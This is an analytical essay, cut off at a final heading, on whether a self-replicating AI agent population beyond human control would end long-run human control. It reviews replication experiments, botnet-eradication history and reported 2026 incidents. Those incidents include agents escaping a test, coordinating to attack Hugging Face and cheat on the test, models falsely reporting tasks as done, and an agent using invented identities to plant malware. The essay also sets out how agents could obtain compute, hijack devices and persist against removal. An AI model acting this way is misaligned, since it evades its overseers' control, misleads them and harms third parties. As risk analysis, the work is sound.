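# Whether a self-sustaining AI population outside human control would end human control over the long-run future

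## What is claimed, and what its terms mean

AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks on computers without a human approving each action. An uncontrolled AI population is a group of these agents, alike or different, that run and copy themselves while no person or organisation can direct or stop the group as a whole. No such population is known to exist, but some AI researchers think one could arise soon. A few of them also claim that once it could sustain itself, humans would permanently lose control over the world's direction.

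*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024), a short question-and-answer post written at the French Center for AI Safety, makes the boldest version of the claim. Autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, is the ability of an AI system to copy itself to new computers, pay for them, and adjust when people try to remove it. Segerie and Gédéon put a 60% chance on "an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control" if a system had this ability in full, including the ability to hide and to resist shutdown. That figure is a judgement, introduced by "I feel", with no calculation behind it, and it does not include the chance that such a system will appear. They think people could probably stop the first clumsy versions, and they do not expect anyone to die right away. They place full ARA beyond the point of no return, yet they also write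 that humans lose control in the long run "if we don't react", which suggests that a reaction could still help.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of AI risks, Grey and Segerie (2025) also describe a "point of no return" after which nobody can restore human oversight. They credit the phrase to "researchers" and cite the 2024 post in the same paragraph, so one of those researchers is Segerie.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) gave a more cautious warning in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 25-author paper that *Science* published in May 2024. They wrote that without sufficient caution "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems". They list copying across the world's servers as one of several routes, alongside winning human trust, acquiring money and forming coalitions. They say the process "could" lead, at worst, to the marginalisation or extinction of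 humanity.

David Krueger of the University of Montreal, one of the 25, argued in the Guardian in March 2026 that "the pieces are falling into place for AI that can survive and reproduce autonomously" (Krueger 2026, *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity*). He was responding to Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages to one another. He wanted governments to act before AI systems become "not only autonomous, but self-sufficient". He called the implications for humanity unknown.

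These four statements come from an overlapping group of people, so they are weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded that some experts in the wider field find loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because the harm could be so large.

### Models, weights and copies

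The AI models at issue are very large files of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which determine what a model produces when a computer runs it. A model alone takes input, returns output and stops, but developers can connect it to tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines agents as models connected to tools and designed to act across many steps on their own. The 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* treats this agency as crucial to any loss of control, because it lets a system operate independently and drift from its intended purpose.

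*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as having replicated itself only if, without human supervision, it has put its weights, its application code and the software environment they run in onto other machines, and the resulting copy works. Stored weights do nothing by themselves, so the copy needs computing power for as long as it runs.

Copies of an AI agent can sit in storage and be started later. Someone can stop a single machine by unplugging it, but stopping copied software requires finding every copy. Segerie and Gédéon point out that an agent "only needs to persist in one place to spread again". A person can also restart the agent by downloading the file and launching it. Unlike separate human beings, an AI system that replicates itself over many computers can pool what all its clones have learned, as Bengio observes in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*.

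An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, and its developer cannot recall it. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further if only a limited group holds them. After thousands of public downloads, they might find it effectively impossible to prevent people from running the model, provided it fits on computers that nobody monitors. The paper describes it as very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model would fit on such computers. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can therefore skip half the difficulty of replicating, which is getting its weights out of the developer's control.

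An AI population is self-sustaining if it can replace lost copies and obtain computing power without deliberate human help. It may still depend on the human economy, renting servers that people built and using electricity that people generate. A population is materially self-sufficient only if it could keep going after humans stopped making chips, generating power and doing repairs. Krueger's "self-sufficient" could mean either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes a "self-sustaining population" that outlives its original task and that no party can shut down. Such a population meets the first definition, but the description doesn't specify whether it would also meet the second.

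### Three senses of control

People who warn that humans could lose control often don't say what kind of control they mean. The word can refer to at least three powers. The power to stop is the ability to shut a system down. The power to direct is the ability to decide what the system does. Long-run steering is the ability to shape how the world goes over centuries.

The power to stop an AI system is different from the power to direct it. Krueger recounts that Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had to run to her computer to stop an agent that had started deleting her inbox. She had briefly lost the power to direct the agent but could still stop it. Long-run steering differs from both because it concerns the world rather than any single system. The AI scientist Stuart Russell uses this sense of control, or one close to it, when he speaks of a transition after which "we no longer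 have a say in what happens", as quoted by Gardels in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*.

Humans can lose the power to stop some programs without losing control over the long-run future. For example, nobody can recall every copy of an old computer virus. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that computer viruses have long spread near-irreversibly and in large numbers without causing the internet to collapse, and concludes that an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems "is not necessarily catastrophic".

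The history of malware shows that people can fail to stop a program without losing control over the long-run future. It leaves open whether the same is true of programs that can earn money, plan and change. Bengio and colleagues use computer worms, a close relative of viruses, to argue in the opposite direction. They point out that people never solved the problem of controlling even these simple programs, and that AI is now adding skill at hacking, social manipulation and planning.

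Humans can also lose long-run steering while they are still able to shut down every AI system. Bengio and colleagues describe companies, governments and militaries that hand decisions to AI systems because rivals who do so would otherwise outcompete them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include both humans passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. An uncontrolled AI population is therefore one of several ways humans could lose long-run steering.

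Official definitions add a complication, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Apollo Research set out in a comparison of the literature. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that a loss of control is irreversible. The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report, by contrast, require that there be "no clear path to regaining control". On that wording, anyone who calls an event a loss of control has already said something about recovery, that is, about whether humans could regain the power they lost. A large part of what needs proving is then inside the definition. (And "no clear path" is weaker than "no path", since people sometimes find a way that was not clear at the start.)

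Stix and colleagues propose rating scenarios on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish "deviation", which does some harm and is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The scales are useful here because a population of agents that nobody could eradicate but that did little damage would score high on persistence and low on severity. The categories fit less well because the claim concerns human disempowerment, in which people are still alive but no longer in control, and Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their scope as too uncertain.

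### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

In the summer of 2026, during a test, agents built on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and "rogue AI" became a phrase in the general news. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, written that October, Sourbut (2026) complains that people who use such phrases talk past one another and could overreact to some things while neglecting others. He separates four kinds of activity: breaking in and breaking out, which have both happened, and full escape and insider infiltration, which remain hypothetical but in his view may not be far off.

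Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this every day. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage at trillions of dollars a year but still calls the problem largely manageable. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes a case of trickery in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, where models tried to get people to insert malware into an open-source software project.

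Breaking out means leaving the closed environment in which a developer has set an agent to work. This usually falls well short of escape, because the computer on which an agent acts need not be the one that holds its weights. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *but have the weights left the server* makes this point about similar incidents at Anthropic, where agents reached the internet from the server on which they were acting but did not get into the parts of the company that hold the weights. The commenter considers taking the weights much harder than getting out of the test environment. An agent that has broken out but left its weights behind still depends, for each next step, on a model running on its developer's chips. The developer can still stop the agent by switching that model off, even if the agent has already done damage.

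In a full escape, the agent would run on computers beyond the developer's control. Insider infiltration, judging by its name, would be the misuse of a trusted position within an organisation, and it could do great harm without any copy of the agent leaving the organisation's computers. So of Sourbut's four kinds, only full escape could by itself start an uncontrolled population, and the escaped copy would first have to keep itself running and multiply. A person could also start such a population without any escape, by downloading an open-weight model, giving it tools and a goal, and leaving it to run on its own. The Singapore Consensus mentions this kind of deliberate release as a possible cause of lost control.

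The claim also differs from the familiar story of a takeover, in which one very capable system pursues one plan. Bengio's essay on rogue AIs is mostly about an autonomous system of that kind, more intelligent than any human and with goals that leave out human welfare. An uncontrolled population needs no common plan. Its members might descend from different models and compete for the same servers, and none of them need aim to rule anything. Tests of whether a model schemes against its developers matter a good deal for the takeover story, but for a population one would want to know how long copies last, what they earn and which of them leave more copies. Defenders would have no master plan to uncover, but they would also face no coordinated opponent.

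### The argument in five steps

Nobody in the sources above sets the argument out formally. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. **The population sustains itself.** Agents outside anyone's control obtain computing power and replace lost copies without deliberate human help.
2. **Humans cannot remove it.** They may manage suppression, which keeps the population small. They cannot manage eradication, which means removing every copy and every way for it to restart.
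3. **Selection moves it away from human interests.** Copies that hide better or earn more leave more copies, so the traits that help them do so spread, whatever their makers intended.
4. **It comes to outweigh humans.** Its resources and abilities grow until its behaviour, and no longer human choice, settles how things go.
5. **The loss becomes permanent.** The new state of the world holds itself in place (the usual term is lock-in), and no later human effort restores long-run steering.

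Most of this is in Segerie and Gédéon's post, which covers some steps at much greater length than others. They give several reasons why removal would fail, including that the original model would already be on file-sharing networks and that shutting down the internet would stop the deliveries that feed cities. They also argue that goals evolve under selection, so behaviour such as playing dead to avoid deletion would spread. For the step at which the population outweighs humans, they offer little more than the statement that natural selection favours AIs, which would compete with people for energy and space. Other parts of the post give reasons to doubt that step. They expect the number of agents to level off, and they think it pretty likely that helpful AI systems will develop alongside. They also compare the result to an endemic virus, which can persist and sometimes kill people without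 controlling society.

Each step depends on the earlier ones, so the argument does not reach its conclusion if any step fails. Computer viruses arguably satisfy the step about removal but none of the later ones. On the first step, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged in February, before the summer's incidents, that agents could not yet operate on their own for as long as loss of control would require.

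Each added step also lowers the probability of the whole chain. The 60% in the 2024 post assumes a system that already survives and resists removal, so it is the probability that the remaining three steps (selection, outweighing and permanence) all happen. If those were equally likely, each given the ones before, each would need a probability of about 84%, because 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.6. A reader who gives each an even chance gets 12.5%, and must still multiply that by the chance that such a system appears at all. These numbers are not measurements, but they show how confident a reader must be about the three steps Segerie and Gédéon argue for most briefly to share their estimate. Even if a step fails, humans could still give away long-run steering by other routes.

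Two philosophical objections to the conclusion apply even if all five steps are true. The economist Robin Hanson denies that humans ever controlled the long-run future, in which case an AI population could not end that control. The other objection is that a plan for the future need not aim at human control. Losing that control would then matter only to the extent that it was useful for something else.

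## What an AI population needs to keep itself running, and how much of it exists

The first step of the argument is that the AI population sustains itself, which requires it to keep getting supplies. A running copy of an AI agent needs weights, hardware to run them on, electricity, and either an income or free computing power. Something also has to repair the copy when it fails, and other copies have to replace it when it stops for good. People provide most of this today, often without knowing it. In this section, control means the power to stop the agents. For each input, that power depends on whether people could cut off the agents' supply without losing their own.

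### The inputs, one by one

Model weights are easy to get. The companies with the strongest models guard theirs, but other developers are not far behind and publish their weights, which nobody can withhold once they are public. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic competes with Zhipu. It had announced its own first model with this ability only five months earlier and had restricted access to it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which does not sell models, also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

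An agent can also keep running without weights of its own. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and a free program that passes each problem to a language model. The model can run elsewhere, so the agent can copy itself by copying only the text files. But the agent then depends on whoever runs the model, and a company can close the agent's account. So the agents that can copy themselves most easily are also the easiest to cut off from a model, at least until they switch to an open-weight model on a machine that no company supervises.

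The strongest models need data-centre chips, which are scarce, and the companies that rent these out can check who their customers are. A small model can run on a single graphics card, and people own far too many of those for anyone to watch. Criminals already take over home devices in bulk. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that the people behind Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under remote command), infected more than two million devices, mostly cheap Android television boxes. Internet providers can help clear such infections. When they quarantined customers whose devices carried Mirai, a botnet from 2016, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customer.

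An AI population would get its electricity along with its hardware. A cloud company pays for the power in its data centre and charges its customers for it. A household pays for the power its television box uses and would hardly notice a few extra watts, so a population on such boxes would depend on power that other people pay for. The power company couldn't cut off the AI without cutting off the house. Anthropic's researchers estimate that a botnet the size of Kimwolf would offer at most the computing power of about 40 H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, according to *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. If each box draws five watts, two million boxes draw 10 megawatts. Forty H100s at full load draw about 28 kilowatts, so the boxes would use several hundred times as much electricity for the same work.

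An agent that rents its computers needs an income, which it would have to get from the human economy, whether by selling services or by fraud. Banks and cloud companies can demand proof of identity, and in 2025 every model failed a simple check of this kind in *RepliBench*, the UK AI Security Institute's set of tests of the abilities that replication requires. The institute expected better image generators to make such checks less effective soon. An agent may also get its computing free. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, imagines an agent running on an account whose owner pays the bill without knowing the agent is there. A cloud company could cut off either kind of agent by closing the account it uses, but it would first have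 to identify that account.

An AI agent with the right skills could fix some of the software problems that arise when servers restart, updates break things or passwords expire, but it could not replace a burnt-out power supply. It would need a technician for that, or it would have to move to another machine. People couldn't easily withhold physical repairs from hijacked machines, because they repair those machines for their own use.

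Replacing lost copies is the one job the agents would have to do themselves, unless a person kept relaunching them. Most experiments on AI replication test how well models do this job. Every copy stops eventually, if only because its owner throws the machine away, and the reproduction number measures whether new copies keep pace with the losses. People can make copying harder by securing the machines that agents would copy themselves to.

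### Living off the human economy

A population that got all of these inputs from the human economy would still not be materially self-sufficient. To be self-sufficient, it would need chip factories, the specialised machines that equip them, mines and chemical plants to supply them, power stations, and robots able to build and repair all of this. No AI system runs anything like this without people, and the experiments below don't test whether one could. Being able to hijack television boxes, however many, would not help an agent manufacture them.

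The two populations could look alike for years, as long as people kept making and powering hardware for their own purposes. They would start to differ if people stopped. Suppose a self-sustaining population has two million devices, which last five years on average and fail at random, and nobody makes any more. About 270,000 devices would still work after ten years, and about 37,000 after twenty. These figures assume the power stays on, but the grid would not run for long without people.

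Permanence is much harder to argue for a population that is only self-sustaining, because it still depends on hardware that people make. Even if people cannot remove the agents today, the population would last only if, for centuries, people kept making hardware that the agents could use and never learned to make hardware that they couldn't. Each new generation of devices would give people another chance to shut the agents out. Such a population also couldn't outlive humanity by much, because driving humans to extinction would cut off its own supplies.

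Someone who believes the loss of control would be permanent could reply that this leverage is mostly theoretical, since people depend on the same chips and grid and would never switch them off to get rid of some software. This is a fair point about a general shutdown, but it applies much less to better locks on new devices, which people would want anyway. A self-sustaining population might also become materially self-sufficient later, by hiring people to build factories or by buying robots. The permanence would then come from the factories, though, and people would have the whole construction period to notice them.

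### Tests of copying up to the summer of 2026

For RepliBench, the AI Security Institute divided replication into four abilities: obtaining weights, getting a copy running on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and holding on to the new machines without coming back under human control. The institute wrote 65 tasks in 20 families and tested seven leading models on them in closed environments, simulating many outside services. In one family, the agent had to put a working copy of itself on other machines in a network, and the testers then checked whether the copy could do the same.

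The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of them when only the hardest variants counted. This scoring is generous, because a model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts at a task has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A failed attempt also has no consequences in a test, but outside one it might get an account closed or alert somebody.

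Models did best on tasks with well-defined steps, such as renting a server or sending cryptocurrency. They did badly at setting up lasting deployments from scratch and at getting past realistic protections on model weights. The institute cautioned that a model probably can't replicate by itself if it fails some of the tasks, and might still be unable to if it passes all of them. The scores could also be too low, because some models reported tasks as complete without having done anything, and some refused to continue after identifying the environment as simulated.

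In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told agents in a controlled network to break into another computer and set up a working copy there, including the weights and the software that lets a model act as an agent. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, succeeded in 6 to 19% of attempts. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33%, using a single A100, an older data-centre chip. Two closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, succeeded in 81% and 33% of attempts. A successful copy could attack another machine and make further copies.

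Only the Qwen agents copied their own model, and they succeeded in at most a third of attempts. The widely reported 81% is the wrong figure for this question because it measures how often Opus 4.6 copied Qwen, a weaker model.

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said that the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Futurism reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, objected that the test machines were "like soft jelly", with weaknesses the researchers had put there on purpose. He thought a company with even a medium level of monitoring would be a much harder target, and that an agent sending 100 gigabytes across the network for every new copy would be noticed.

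O'Reilly is surely right about well-run companies, but his objection is weaker for machines that nobody monitors, and the point about size depends on the model. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up 54 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, and common compression methods reduce that to about 14. The objection still holds for the largest models. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs so many resources.

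Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described another prototype in his newsletter, Import AI. It is a worm that carries a language model and runs it on the graphics chips of the machines it infects. The worm found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited 53% of those, and then copied itself in 88% of those cases, for an overall success rate of about 37%. Its makers gave it ready-made tools for the copying step, so the 88% overstates its ability to copy itself unaided. Readers of the newsletter pointed out that the worm avoids commercial models because a vendor can revoke access. It relies on other people's chips instead, and one reader asked how many new, poorly protected machines it would need to last for weeks, which the test was not designed to measure.

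### The summer's incidents and Amodei's warning

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test that OpenAI was running. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated, and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) quotes its findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack, looking for a way to cheat on the test.

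On this evidence, the agents almost certainly could not have carried on without OpenAI's computers. They reached other people's systems, but METR's account of the attack covers messages and cheating, and gives no sign that the agents set themselves up on hardware of their own. Aguirre treats that as a further step, in which an agent finds an outside provider and is "no longer tethered to OpenAI". Until an agent takes that step, its developer can switch it off. The evidence is incomplete because METR did not investigate a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

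As Techdirt describes them, two of the year's other incidents also left no agent with computers of its own. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. A wiki can store notes after the agents that wrote them have stopped, but it can't run a model. In the other, during tests at the AI Security Institute, the agent that tried to get malware into an open-source project used invented human identities.

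In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a much more alarming forecast in an essay that called for the industry to slow down. He pointed to the Hugging Face attack and wrote that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months, as a "persistent botnet" that he thought could cause billions of dollars in damage.

Some critics thought the summer's events were a poor basis for this. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" inside sandboxes with extremely lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, called the Hugging Face hack negligence. Techdirt's Glyn Moody considers the word "rogue" unhelpful because it makes software sound human.

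In other words, these agents got out because they were badly contained rather than because they rebelled. That explanation seems right, and it is a good reason not to infer from their actions that they wanted to escape. But it has little bearing on Amodei's forecast, since a person can start an uncontrolled population on purpose. If anything, lax security at a leading developer makes it more likely that one starts by accident.

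John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said the fear would be more realistic if there were evidence that models could replicate on other systems, but that today's smart models need massive data centres and very little hardware in the world can host them. Palisade had published evidence of replication in May, though with models far smaller than the ones he meant. The disagreement between Thickstun and Amodei therefore depends on how small a model can be and still do the work.

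### Anthropic's experiments on cheap devices

Anthropic researchers William Zhou and Daniel Freeman examined that question in a study the company published on 12 October 2026. They looked at household devices, which are plentiful and badly protected, and tested the parts of the problem separately.

To test whether such devices could run a useful model, the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion parameters, across them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, so an answer of a thousand tokens would take about 43 minutes. The researchers divided up and installed the model themselves, as the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) explains in *Claude团队又搞事*. The experiment is therefore evidence that the hardware is good enough, but it doesn't show whether an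 agent could get itself onto such devices.

A model split across 15 boxes needs all of them online at once, a constraint that a simple worm doesn't have. If each box is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are online together only 46% of the time. A real population would need spare boxes, or software that moves the work around when one goes offline.

To test the copying itself, Zhou and Freeman built a closed network of eight emulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the Zhipu model described above, installed a much weaker model with 8 billion parameters rather than a copy of itself. That model reached all eight devices in four of the five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had made the break-in trivial by leaving the devices without a login check, so they call the result an upper bound on success in the real world.

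Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters did less well. They could carry out many of the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, got another small model running on eight of nine types of hardware, and notes from earlier attempts raised its success rate. Setting up the model took 28 to 51 hours with the smaller of two models in charge and 71 to 150 hours with the larger, according to Centrum.cz.

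Anthropic says that for now the floor and the ceiling do not meet, presumably meaning that the smallest model that can do the whole job is still too large to run on cheap devices. The company expects small models to become capable of autonomous replication by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and expects small replicators that carry their own weights soon after. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the company also stresses it has not shown an AI system spreading by itself across real household devices.

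Outside experts mostly found the direction plausible but argued about the date and the importance. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a well-known study of the Mirai botnet, also expects self-replicating models to arrive. But he calls Anthropic's use of the term "somewhat of a misnomer", because a worm or virus puts a complete copy of itself on each machine, while the model would be split across many. He thinks AI will automate work that botnet makers now do by hand, such as adapting malware to new devices, and will change the economics of attack and defence more than it will make new things possible.

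Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was harsher and saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", as quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider after the summer's incidents, but said that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

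Martin's suspicion is understandable, since Anthropic sells AI models and benefits when people think of them as powerful. But the company also published the weaknesses of its own tests, and they mean that the forecast only extends a trend in what small models can do once the break-in is easy. Small models could reach GLM-5.2's score by December, as forecast, and still fail against ordinary devices with a working login. Stronger confirmation would be a small open-weight model that copied its own weights from one unmodified device to another, several times, without help. In November, La Nouvelle Tribune was still calling the danger theoretical.

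### What the evidence reviews got right

Results since February 2026 weaken, but do not overturn, the International AI Safety Report's judgement that agents could not yet work alone for as long as loss of control would require. In July, a large group of agents kept up an operation that nobody had planned for most of a week, and in October, small models worked for days to set up other models on unfamiliar hardware. But the July agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and Anthropic's researchers supplied the machines in October. None of these agents had to find its own computing power for months, as a self-sustaining population would.

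*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, the October 2026 review, rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative", based on two studies with conflicting results. The rating covers systems up to mid-2025, so it was already out of date when published. Since then, Palisade's agents have completed the entire copying sequence with open-weight models.

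The reviewers' criticism of methods has held up better. They found no study, on any of the eight properties they examined, whose results they could confidently extend to real conditions. The Palisade and Anthropic experiments have the same weakness, because in both the researchers made the machines easy to break into. The reviewers suspect that nobody can responsibly run much better tests of the most dangerous abilities. A fully realistic test of replication, for example, would mean letting an agent loose on other people's computers. The first realistic evidence of a self-sustaining population may therefore come from someone finding one, and the reviewers warn that the most severe incidents may be impossible to detect.

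## When such a population spreads, and when it can be removed

If somebody found a self-sustaining AI population, whether it was growing would matter more than its size. A population that is dying out will disappear without intervention, so ten copies that are multiplying may outlast a thousand that are not replacing themselves. The next step of the argument is that people could not remove such a population, so control here again means the power to stop it.

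### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists track a disease by its reproduction number, R, and the same idea works for software. For an AI population, R is the average number of new running copies that one copy starts before it is removed. It depends on how often each copy starts new ones and how long it lasts. An agent that starts a new copy every ten days on average and survives for twelve days has an R of 1.2. If defenders remove each copy three days sooner, R falls to 0.9.

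Nobody has measured R for AI agents in the wild. R can't be calculated from the replication experiments, because they recorded how often agents managed to copy themselves but not how long a copy would last on a machine whose owner wanted to remove it.

On average, a population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. Luck matters a great deal while there are only a few copies, though. Mathematicians describe this with a branching process, a model in which each copy leaves a random number of successors. Let q be the probability that everything descended from one founder eventually dies out. If the founder leaves k copies, all k of their lines must die out too, which happens with probability qᵏ if the lines don't affect each other. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

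q = f(q) = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + …

where pₖ is the probability that a copy leaves exactly k successors. The extinction probability is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. When R is below 1, the only solution in that range is 1 itself, so the line is certain to die out.

Suppose the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counting independent chance events. Then f(q) = e^(R(q − 1)), and for R = 1.2 the solution is q ≈ 0.69. At this R, an agent that starts from a single copy will usually fail, even though it more than replaces itself on average. But the probability that ten independent founders all fail is 0.69^10, or about 0.02.

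Real founders may not be independent, since copies of the same model share weaknesses and one patch could remove all of them. Success may also vary more between copies than the Poisson model assumes, with most dying quickly and a few reaching places where they can make many more copies. If the number of new copies follows a geometric distribution instead, q is 1/R, or 0.83 at R = 1.2, and ten independent founders all fail 16% of the time. A few failed escapes would be poor evidence of safety under either distribution, since even in the Poisson case three in a row would all die out about a third of the time.

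### Why R below 1 is not enough

If R is below 1, every line of copies eventually dies out, but the population can persist if new lines keep starting. Developers may let more agents escape, and people may launch open-weight agents and lose track of them, or release them on purpose. Let I be the number of new copies that arrive in these ways each generation. A population of N copies then becomes RN + I in the next generation, so it levels off at N = I/(1 − R). With R = 0.9 and 100 arrivals per generation, it levels off at about 1,000 copies.

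The standing population is very sensitive to R when R is close to 1. With the same 100 arrivals, an R of 0.99 sustains 10,000 copies and an R of 0.5 sustains only 200. If the arrivals stopped, the 1,000 copies would shrink by 10% per generation, and the expected number would fall below one after about 66 generations.

While new copies keep arriving, people can suppress the population but not eradicate it. Bomford and O'Brien (2020) say in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, which dates from the mid-1990s, that eradication also needs a fixed end date, because without one it is just continuing control. They cite a count of 27 successful eradications of insect pests in California, 15 of them of the same fruit fly species.

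Suppression also takes continued effort. In one Australian nature reserve, clearing out foxes by baiting cost $18,000, and keeping new ones out then cost about $16,000 a year. Landcare Research's *Eradication or control to zero density on near-shore islands?* concludes that, on islands pests can reach from the mainland, control to zero density is feasible only if people stop immigration or catch newcomers before they breed. For software, that would mean finding escaped agents before they copy themselves. If defenders got R down to 0.1 this way, 100 arrivals would sustain only about 111 copies.

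### Stored copies as a seed bank

Even if defenders removed every running copy of an agent built on an open-weight model, anyone with a stored copy of the model could start it again. Stored copies work much like what ecologists call a seed bank, the seeds in the soil that let weeds return after a gardener has pulled them all up. A file on a backup drive uses no computing power and sends no traffic, and thousands of people may keep one for ordinary reasons.

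How much the seed bank matters depends on R. If R is still 1.2, about 31% of restarts from a single copy will take hold, so undoing an eradication takes about three restarts on average. If defenders have lowered R to 0.9, each restart produces about ten copies in total, including the first, and then dies out. The seed bank is therefore a strong objection to eradication but a much weaker one to suppression.

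Stored weights can become obsolete, though they don't decay as seeds do. An agent restarted after five years would face newer devices, patched security holes and defenders with better AI. It is hard to say how quickly this would lower its R, because a lot of old and insecure hardware stays in use.

### What happened to worms and botnets

Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in November 2008, is probably the best record of what happens after defenders win. Microsoft had already published a patch for the weakness the worm exploited, but a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009. An industry group then cut the worm off from its makers by taking over the internet addresses from which it got instructions. The makers abandoned it, so defenders only had to clean up the infected machines.

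*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used almost six years of records to follow that clean-up in 62 countries. Infections kept rising until about the end of 2010, when the worm seems to have run out of vulnerable machines. They then fell by a median of 37% a year, but nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. At that pace, going from a million infected machines to one would take about 30 years.

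Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found that infections fell no faster in countries with a centre than in those without. One explanation they offer is that internet providers didn't bother with the cleanup because Conficker no longer did anything. They think this was a mistake, since 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious botnet, also showed up in the Conficker records.

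Mozi, a botnet of household devices, was still within its 2019 size range in 2025, despite a late 2023 update that removed the malware from infected devices. Either its makers or the Chinese authorities sent the update, and many people thought it had ended Mozi. Over ten months in 2025, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen counted about 12,500 infected hosts a day in *MoZombie*. Earlier researchers had found 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022.

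No one was running Mozi by then. Mohammed and colleagues saw no new versions or instructions, and the most recent security hole it exploited dated from 2022. Half the infections lasted less than about ten hours, but new ones replaced them and the population stayed stable, which means its R was almost exactly 1. The average infection lasted about two days, so ten months covers roughly 150 generations. Over that many generations, even an R of 0.99 would have shrunk the botnet by more than three-quarters. The researchers suspect that new infections continue because people keep connecting old, vulnerable devices to the internet. At one Pakistani provider, the number of infected addresses jumped from 4 to 1,014.

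These cases support the claim that people may never eradicate software that copies itself. They are much weaker evidence that a serious effort would fail, because hardly anyone was trying. Conficker had become harmless to most of the people who would have had to pay for removing it, while quarantining customers worked well against Mirai. An AI population that kept doing damage would attract more effort than Conficker did. However, AI agents might be able to change their own methods after their makers left, which neither botnet could do.

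Mozi also has a weak point that had no equivalent in the Conficker clean-up. 710 long-lived infected machines held much of the network together, and the researchers think removing them could disrupt it badly. An AI population would have a similar weakness only if its copies had to stay in touch, which they wouldn't if each could run and spread independently.

### Smallpox, rinderpest and islands

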